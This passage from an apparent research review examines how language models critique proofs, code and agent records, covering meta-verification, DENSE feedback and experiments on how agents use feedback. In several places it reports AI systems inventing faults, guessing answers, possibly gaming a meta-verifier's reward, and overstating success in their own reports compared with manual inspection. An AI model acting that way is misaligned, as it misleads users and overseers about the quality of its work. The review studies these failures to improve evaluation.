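Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that scores it 0 but identifies a sound step elsewhere as the error still earns the full reward of 1, so training reinforces the false criticism along with the correct score.

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a second critic, the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, then judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had rated, then included its rating in the verifier's reward:

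*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

*R*_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the reward multiplies these terms, the verifier that reports an error in a correct step gets a reward of 0 if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0, even though its score for the proof is exactly right.

After this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but it scored the proofs no more accurately than before. Quality ratings also take the values 0, 0.5 and 1, so the share of analyses that fell short of full marks dropped from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%.

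These figures are encouraging, but the meta-verifier that produced the ratings also provided part of the reward. The verifier may therefore have learned both to invent fewer faults and to write analyses that this meta-verifier rates highly. An analysis can also get a lower rating because a fault it identifies is real but doesn't justify the score it gives. *CAPE* (2025), which uses the same three-part reward, reports that verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. That wording doesn't specify whether these are percentages of individual issues or of whole critiques.

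#### Training a model to criticise its own proofs

Shao and colleagues also trained the model that writes the proofs to assess them. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and self-critique quality at 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof and said it was correct would receive nothing, but one that wrote an equally worthless proof and accurately explained what was wrong with it would receive 0.24.

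Human experts judged that the resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. It did this without looking anything up or using a formal proof checker. This is strong evidence that a trained model can usefully criticise its own work without external evidence.

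The training did use external evidence, though. Mathematicians scored proofs and rated critiques, and the models learned from those judgements. In the last two rounds, groups of verifiers and meta-verifiers labelled new proofs automatically, but these models had already learned from the mathematicians' judgements. A developer without such data for a new kind of task could not copy the method directly.

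### Stronger models can still give the wrong reason

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict on a proof comes with a sound explanation. Eleven models judged 888 proofs written by language models, on material from university courses, mathematics contests and doctoral exams. Experts had marked the errors in each proof, and another model compared each critique with their notes. This grading model agreed with human judges 96.7% of the time.

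The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons | Share of correct rejections without sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
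| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

GPT-5.5 made fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 and caught more faulty proofs. But when it rejected a faulty proof, its explanation was inadequate slightly more often. Some of these explanations were incomplete rather than false, so not all of them are confabulations.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest false alarms of the five, but it also accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. Its low false alarm rate may therefore reflect leniency rather than a better understanding of the proofs.

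*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four smaller models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at checking olympiad proofs. In this test, greater capability mainly reduced missed faults. The smaller models accepted faulty proofs more often, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while the two groups' average false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

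The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. A strict step-by-step prompt led models to reject many correct proofs, and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and faulty proofs) by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues then combined 12 judgements from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the judgements were favourable. This reduced false alarms and missed faults in the smaller models without further training or external evidence, although each proof needed 12 calls to the model.

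Stronger models also need their claims of success checked. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) compared agents' own reports of success with manual inspection and found large gaps for every agent. Weaker models stopped too early more often, but a stronger model did not make up for an agent design without explicit checks of the files the agent produced.

### The missing comparison at equal cost

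None of these studies compares a second critic against external evidence on the same compute budget. Checking can take a lot of computation when models do all of it. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues began with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques before the first revision. They could have used the same computation to try translating the proofs into the language of a formal proof checker such as Lean, whose verdict on a translated proof would be guaranteed correct.

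The closest later result comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one.

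Song matched the number of reviews but not the computation they used, and included no condition with tests or documents. Some of the underlying records are also doubtful. Song excluded one set of reviews because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

A fair experiment would give two critics the same drafts and the same resources. One would use the resources to get an additional critic's judgement, and the other would use them to run tests or search for documents. The experimenters would then need to check every reported fault as well as the final answers.

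### What fair tests of self-correction require

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed earlier research and found that self-correction worked when reliable external feedback was available, and also when models had been fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) on large amounts of data. No study had reliably shown that ordinary prompting was enough, except in tasks that suited self-correction unusually well, such as those with answers that a model could break into parts and check separately. Kamoi and colleagues identified the feedback, rather than the revision, as the main bottleneck.

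They also criticised the way many experiments had measured success. Some used the correct answer to guide the revision, which a real system can't do. Others started with an unnecessarily weak first answer. For example, a model might be told to "Summarise this article", and the critic's prompt might then ask whether the summary is under 100 words. The revision will probably score better on length, but only because the first prompt left out the limit. A fair test would include the limit in the first prompt.

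For a fair comparison, an agent that can search the web while criticising an answer should also be able to search before writing the first draft. Otherwise, the experiment may show only that documents improve answers, not that criticism adds anything. Test results aren't available until a program has been written, but an experimenter can still give the agent the same test examples and execution tools for its first attempt.

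Kamoi and colleagues separate two questions that papers often confuse. One is whether revision improves on the model's best first answer. The other is whether self-correction does better than other uses of the same computation, such as taking a vote among several answers. A method can improve on the first answer without doing better than those alternatives, as retrying without any critique showed on some of the GPT-4 puzzles.

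### What later training adds

Work since that survey has relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several such methods and credits reinforcement learning with making self-correction usable, rather than training on examples of good corrections. Among these methods, SCoRe rewards a model over several turns of answering and revising, and S²R trains checking and correcting as separate skills.

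These methods don't show that evidence has become unnecessary. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, reports that these methods often use rewards from answers that a program can check, or judgements from another model. It also reports that some leading models still struggled to correct themselves unaided, partly because of hallucinations and unreliable checking. A trained critic can therefore benefit from past test results when it has no tests for the current task, but training can't supply facts that only a new test would reveal.

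Some newer systems combine training with fresh evidence. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a critic learns from whether programs pass or fail when run, then writes a short critique of each new program and estimates its chance of passing. The system runs only the most promising programs. If they all fail, it returns the critiques to the model that writes the code. A good critic can reduce the number of tests, but the system still relies on tests to determine which programs pass.

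*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses meta-verification only during training, to produce examples for an olympiad model. When the finished system solves problems, no second critic checks its criticisms of a new proof. This saves computation, but the system has to rely on what the model learned in training.

### How often current models guess

Current models still often give an answer when they don't know it. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%. Both figures are from November 2026, with the models at their maximum effort setting.

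This test measures answers, not critiques. The firm's page on the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + unanswered)

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its rate is 18 out of the 30 it didn't answer correctly, or 60%, although only 18% of its responses are wrong. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false, and it is even less informative about how many of its criticisms are false.

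A model that answers more questions correctly isn't necessarily less likely to guess on the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, as the benchmark's description implies, it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That gives a guessing rate of roughly 51% to 63%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4%, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters had the next lowest, at 8%.

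A tendency to guess could matter when a critic relies on memory, for example to say what a programming library does or which paper first proposed a method. It may matter less when the draft contains everything the critic needs. Even then, a critic can misread the text it is given, as GPT-4 misread the edges listed in its graph colouring prompts. A test of factual recall would not detect this kind of error.

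## Does better-grounded feedback lead to better work?

Better-grounded feedback often leads to better work, but the gain also depends on how the agent uses the feedback. In a September 2026 experiment, adding the real test output to the record of a first attempt raised four models' success rates on the next attempt by 3 to 12 percentage points. For two of the models, a well-organised account of the same record without any test output led to higher success rates than adding the test output did.

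True feedback doesn't help when the agent lacks the skill to act on it, ignores it, or abandons an approach that was already working. In *Honest Lying*, for example, most of the new reflections named the right object, but the agent solved only 3 of 16 tasks. A revision can also improve the work when the feedback is false, as some of CRITIC's did.

### Nearly perfect feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use feedback from a critic that knows the answer. A solver model answers a question. If the solver is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini receives the correct answer, plus the full worked solution where one exists, and explains the mistake without giving the answer away. The solver then tries again with all its earlier answers and feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

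The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They improved mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target accuracy, the score a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% below the target.

Another model, o4-mini, sorted the problems that the Claude models never solved by cause. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset and the version of Claude, to the solver's failure to use good feedback. It attributed up to 31% to poor feedback, so giving the feedback writer the correct answer evidently doesn't guarantee a sound critique.

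Jiang and colleagues call the solver's failure "feedback resistance", but the term covers both ignoring feedback and failing to apply it correctly. In one task, the solver had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds. A solver could try to correct a wrong step and still miscalculate it. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often repeated the same one or two wrong options, which looks more like ignoring the feedback.

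Detailed feedback still helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Some of that gain may have come from the worked solution, since the experimenters masked its final answer but not its intermediate steps.

A true message can also leave out what the agent needs. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) varied the message that two models received when a program rejected their moves in 50 text games. Giving the location of the error and the value found there was barely better than giving the raw error message. When the message also listed the permitted alternatives, success was 42 to 44 points higher than with the raw message. The list gives away part of the solution, so this gain doesn't come from a better diagnosis alone.

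### Feedback that agents ignore

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) uses tasks in which the group of tools that works reliably changes partway through, and the agent has to switch. It reports that an explicit message that a tool was unavailable hardly changed how well two recent models adapted. GPT-5.5 scored 0.06 with a bare failure notice and 0.05 with the explicit message, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.36 and 0.34. Each model had only four or five runs with the explicit message.

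Agents may also make little use of stored lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the lessons that agents had drawn from past attempts with corrupted text, irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. Success rates changed little in most tests. In one system, removing the lessons lowered success, but replacing them with filler worked about as well as keeping them, so whether the lessons were true could have made little difference there.

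Agents relied much more on full records of past successes than on lessons, which were often vague. This suggests that feedback should keep the specific actions and results that an agent can reuse.

### How DENSE organises an attempt

DENSE, Liu and colleagues' system for condensing an agent's record into feedback, keeps those details and arranges them by subtask. Suppose an agent has to read a small spreadsheet file, `sales.csv`, save the total in `summary.json` and draw a bar chart in `chart.png`. The agent first tries a data library that isn't installed, then reads the file with the wrong separator. It finally uses Python's built-in tools, saves the total and reads it back as 30. For the chart, it tries three plotting tools, but none is available, so it produces no chart.

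DENSE gives a language model the actions and their results in order. The model identifies the first run of actions that share a single purpose, groups them into a subtask and summarizes it. It repeats this for the rest of the record, then groups the subtasks into larger ones until only a few main phases remain. In this example, the work on the summary and the work on the chart become separate branches of a tree.

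Next, DENSE works up from the bottom of the tree, merging consecutive attempts at the same subtask into a "shortcut". A shortcut records what failed, what worked, the evidence for the outcome and anything still unfinished. The shortcut for the summary keeps the two failed attempts, the method that worked and the check that returned 30. The shortcut for the chart lists the three missing tools and the missing file.

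DENSE also tracks open issues. Early in the example, the agent finds that `summary.json` is missing. DENSE closes this issue only when a later record gives concrete evidence of recovery, in this case that the agent saved the file and read it back. Nothing resolves the missing chart, so that issue rises to the top of the tree and the whole task remains incomplete.

In DENSE, a program checks that every closed issue cites evidence and that the cited records exist. If the model's response fails the checks twice, DENSE marks that subtask's state as unknown. As with InternReviewer's references, a false claim could still pass if it cites a real record.

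The final feedback briefly describes the finished summary, including the command that saved it, and discusses the chart in detail. "Complete" means only that the record appears to satisfy the task. If the agent's script had skipped a row of the spreadsheet, the total would have been wrong, and reading the file back would have confirmed only that the total had been saved.

### One first attempt, several second attempts

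Liu and colleagues tested DENSE on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks in software, data processing and scientific computing. Every feedback method worked from the same first attempt. The same agent then tried again in a fresh environment with no memory of that attempt, so only the feedback carried over. Hidden tests scored both attempts, and the researchers ran each comparison three times. DeepSeek attempted only 81 of the tasks because it couldn't process images or video.

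Each method gets only one new attempt from the original starting point, so extra chances can't explain a gain. Without feedback, that attempt should on average succeed as often as the first.

In the self-reflection condition, the agent received the raw record and had to draw its own lessons. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the DENSE feedback, a simpler critique that rated every action in one pass, and general advice based only on the task description. In the last condition, the agent received the raw record, the first attempt's score and the output of the hidden tests.

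| Feedback | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, tasks passed | 44.6% | 51.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| General advice (change in points) | −3.4 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +4.5 |
| Self-reflection on the raw record | −6.0 | +12.4 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| Every action rated in one pass | 0.0 | +10.7 | +4.5 | +8.6 |
| DENSE | +7.9 | +21.8 | +7.1 | +11.6 |
| Raw record plus real test output | +0.4 | +15.2 | +15.4 | +14.6 |

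The most direct evidence on grounding is a comparison of the raw record with and without the score and test output. Adding them raised the pass rate by 6.4 points for MiniMax, 2.9 for DeepSeek, 11.6 for GPT-5.5 and 7.9 for Kimi. However, the same tests also scored the second attempt, so their output may have revealed what the agent needed to do to pass, which an agent in ordinary use rarely knows.

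### Where DENSE's gain came from

DENSE beat self-reflection on all four models, by 3.4 to 13.9 points. Both methods started from the same full record, so DENSE's advantage didn't come from extra observations. Part of it came from better organisation. Another part may have come from using Gemini to write the DENSE feedback, whereas each self-reflecting agent interpreted the record itself.

Gemini also wrote the one-pass critique, and DENSE beat that by 2.6 to 11.1 points, so Gemini's involvement doesn't explain all of DENSE's gain. DENSE's analysis was more expensive, though. For GPT-5.5, the feedback cost an estimated 14 cents per task, about ten times as much as the one-pass critique. Even so, the second attempt and the feedback together cost 37% less than the first attempt.

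Liu and colleagues also retested the system with GPT-5.5 after removing parts of it. Full DENSE raised the pass rate by 7.1 points, a single summary of the whole record without a tree raised it by 4.1, and a tree without shortcuts or issue tracking raised it by 3.7. The researchers didn't measure the separate contribution of the rule about evidence of recovery.

In one case, DENSE's feedback contained the answer. On its first attempt at recovering a 23-character password, Kimi found fragments of 11 and 12 characters but never saved a result. DENSE joined the fragments in its feedback and noted that Kimi still had to write the password to a file. On the next attempt, Kimi did so with its third tool call.

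With the one-pass critique, the agent worked out the same password and printed it but never saved it. DENSE's critique therefore helped by connecting what the agent had found to a requirement it had not yet met, though Gemini had also done some of the remaining work. DENSE succeeded in two of three runs of this task, while Liu and colleagues' comparison methods without test output succeeded in none.

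None of these results measures confabulated feedback. Liu and colleagues didn't count false statements in the feedback, so DENSE's feedback may have improved the agents' work while containing at least as many invented faults or causes as feedback from the other methods.

### Why the real test output lost on two models

The real test output did worse than DENSE on MiniMax and DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues explain the MiniMax result by comparing each second attempt with the first. Of the 267 first attempts, 119 succeeded and 148 failed.

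| MiniMax-M2.7 | Earlier successes lost, of 119 | Earlier failures repaired, of 148 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 36 | 20 | −16 |
| Raw record plus test output | 37 | 38 | +1 |
| DENSE | 9 | 30 | +21 |

MiniMax repaired more failures with the test output than with DENSE, but it also lost far more of its earlier successes. It lost 37 with the test output, and in 32 of those cases it made no tool calls on the second attempt. The same happened in 27 of the 36 losses after self-reflection, but in none of the runs with DENSE.

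The agent may have read a record of finished work and concluded that nothing was left to do, although its instructions said that the environment was new and that it had to recreate every required file. If all 32 of those runs had succeeded, the pass rate with test output would have been about 57%, compared with 52% for DENSE. Self-reflection produced the same behaviour without any test output, so the problem seems to lie in how MiniMax responded to the raw record.

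*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) analyses feedback in terms of such recoveries and disruptions. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of tasks without feedback, and feedback rescues a share *r* of its failures but disrupts a share *d* of its successes, the success rate changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

Feedback therefore helps only if

*p* < *r* / (*r* + *d*).

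With the test output, MiniMax repaired 26% of its failures and lost 31% of its successes. At those rates, repairs and losses cancel out when 45% of first attempts succeed. MiniMax's actual first-attempt success rate was 44.6%, so it gained almost nothing. With DENSE, it repaired 20% of its failures and lost 8% of its successes, which raises the break-even rate to 73%. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a second attempt without feedback would also succeed on some different tasks.

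*Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) reports that agents flagged correct answers as wrong even after seeing the results of their actions, at rates above 44% in multi-turn tasks. An agent that acts on this mistake may discard a correct answer.

Liu and colleagues do not break down repairs and losses for DeepSeek, so it is unknown why DENSE beat the test output by 6.6 points for that model. DeepSeek already gained 12.4 points from the raw record, and the test output added less for it than for any other model.

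### Copying the failed attempt

Experiments with small models suggest another way raw records can do harm. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the prompt included a failed tool call and its true error message, the models became more likely to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

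About 83% of the effect came from the text of the failed call, so a clearer error message would do little to prevent it. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. DENSE also condenses failed attempts into short descriptions, which might give it a similar advantage, although Gumaan didn't test models as large as those in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Code models show a similar tendency. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, models that saw their own failed program nearly copied it in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more problems when they started afresh than when they saw the failed program, but at 7 billion parameters this difference was no longer statistically significant. For the two smaller models, seeing the real test output had no measurable benefit over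 being told only that the program had failed.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the effect of seeing a failed program from the effect of learning how it failed. Three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters retried 290 problems for which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. They solved 8 when shown a failed program, 26 when also told what the tests had found, and 26 when given neither. Accurate test results made up for the harm of showing the failed program, but the models did no better than when they started afresh.

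### Feedback about a different failure

Feedback sometimes helps even when it describes a failure that didn't happen. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a small model write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. After a failure, another program identified what had gone wrong and added a fixed diagnosis with instructions, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The model then had up to five new attempts, each starting from the original scene.

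| Feedback after 252 failed attempts | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Matched to the agent's own failure | 85.3% |
| Taken from other attempts, with a different type of failure where possible | 86.1% |
| The same instructions every time | 86.1% |

The last two rows suggest that any sensible instructions for the task would produce the gain, so comparing only the first two rows is not enough to attribute it to a correct diagnosis of the failure. Given the uncertainty, matched feedback could still be up to about 5 points better, or 6 points worse, than feedback about a different failure.

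Instructions that don't suit the task can do harm. In another task, the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the fixed feedback was to grasp objects at the centre. Recovery was 82.5% with this feedback and 97.5% without it. The program may still have correctly detected that the grasp had failed.

In an earlier test, the model wrote its own critique from the failed program and its execution log. It recovered 56.0% of failures, fewer than it did with plain retries. Aphale and Singh didn't check whether the critiques were true, so it's unclear whether the model misdiagnosed the failures or couldn't use its diagnoses.

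### Training agents on better-informed critiques

An agent can also learn from critiques during training and then work without a critic. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues had the model Gemma 4 31B review the actions of agents that handled airline and retail customers. When the model judged an important action wrong, it explained the mistake and supplied a better action. The researchers then trained the agents to produce both the explanation and the correction.

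One version of the critic had information that the agent lacked, including the correct actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's full situation. The other had only the conversation so far, the company's rules, the available tools and the action under review. Both used the same detailed prompt and reviewed the same attempts.

| Customer-service tasks completed | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
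|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |
| Trained on critiques without privileged information | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Trained on critiques with privileged information | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |

Removing the privileged information lowered performance by 7.5 points on average, but the agents still did better than before training. The critic could still see the results of the agent's tool calls in the conversation, so the comparison measures how much an answer key helps a critic that already has ordinary evidence.

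The answer key could improve training by helping the critic avoid inventing mistakes, find more real ones, or suggest better corrections. Zeng and colleagues didn't count false critiques, so the 7.5 points can't be attributed to fewer confabulations.

A separate comparison shows that the explanations themselves were useful. Agents trained only to explain their mistakes did better than agents trained only to correct them with all four models, in both customer service and online shopping. The average difference was 5 points, although one model's 17.7-point gain in shopping accounts for much of it.

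Gemma 4 31B also improved after training on critiques of its own attempts, from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in shopping. It wrote those critiques with access to privileged information. The test without that information covered only the three smaller models, so it is unknown whether Gemma 4 31B would have improved from self-critiques based on ordinary evidence.
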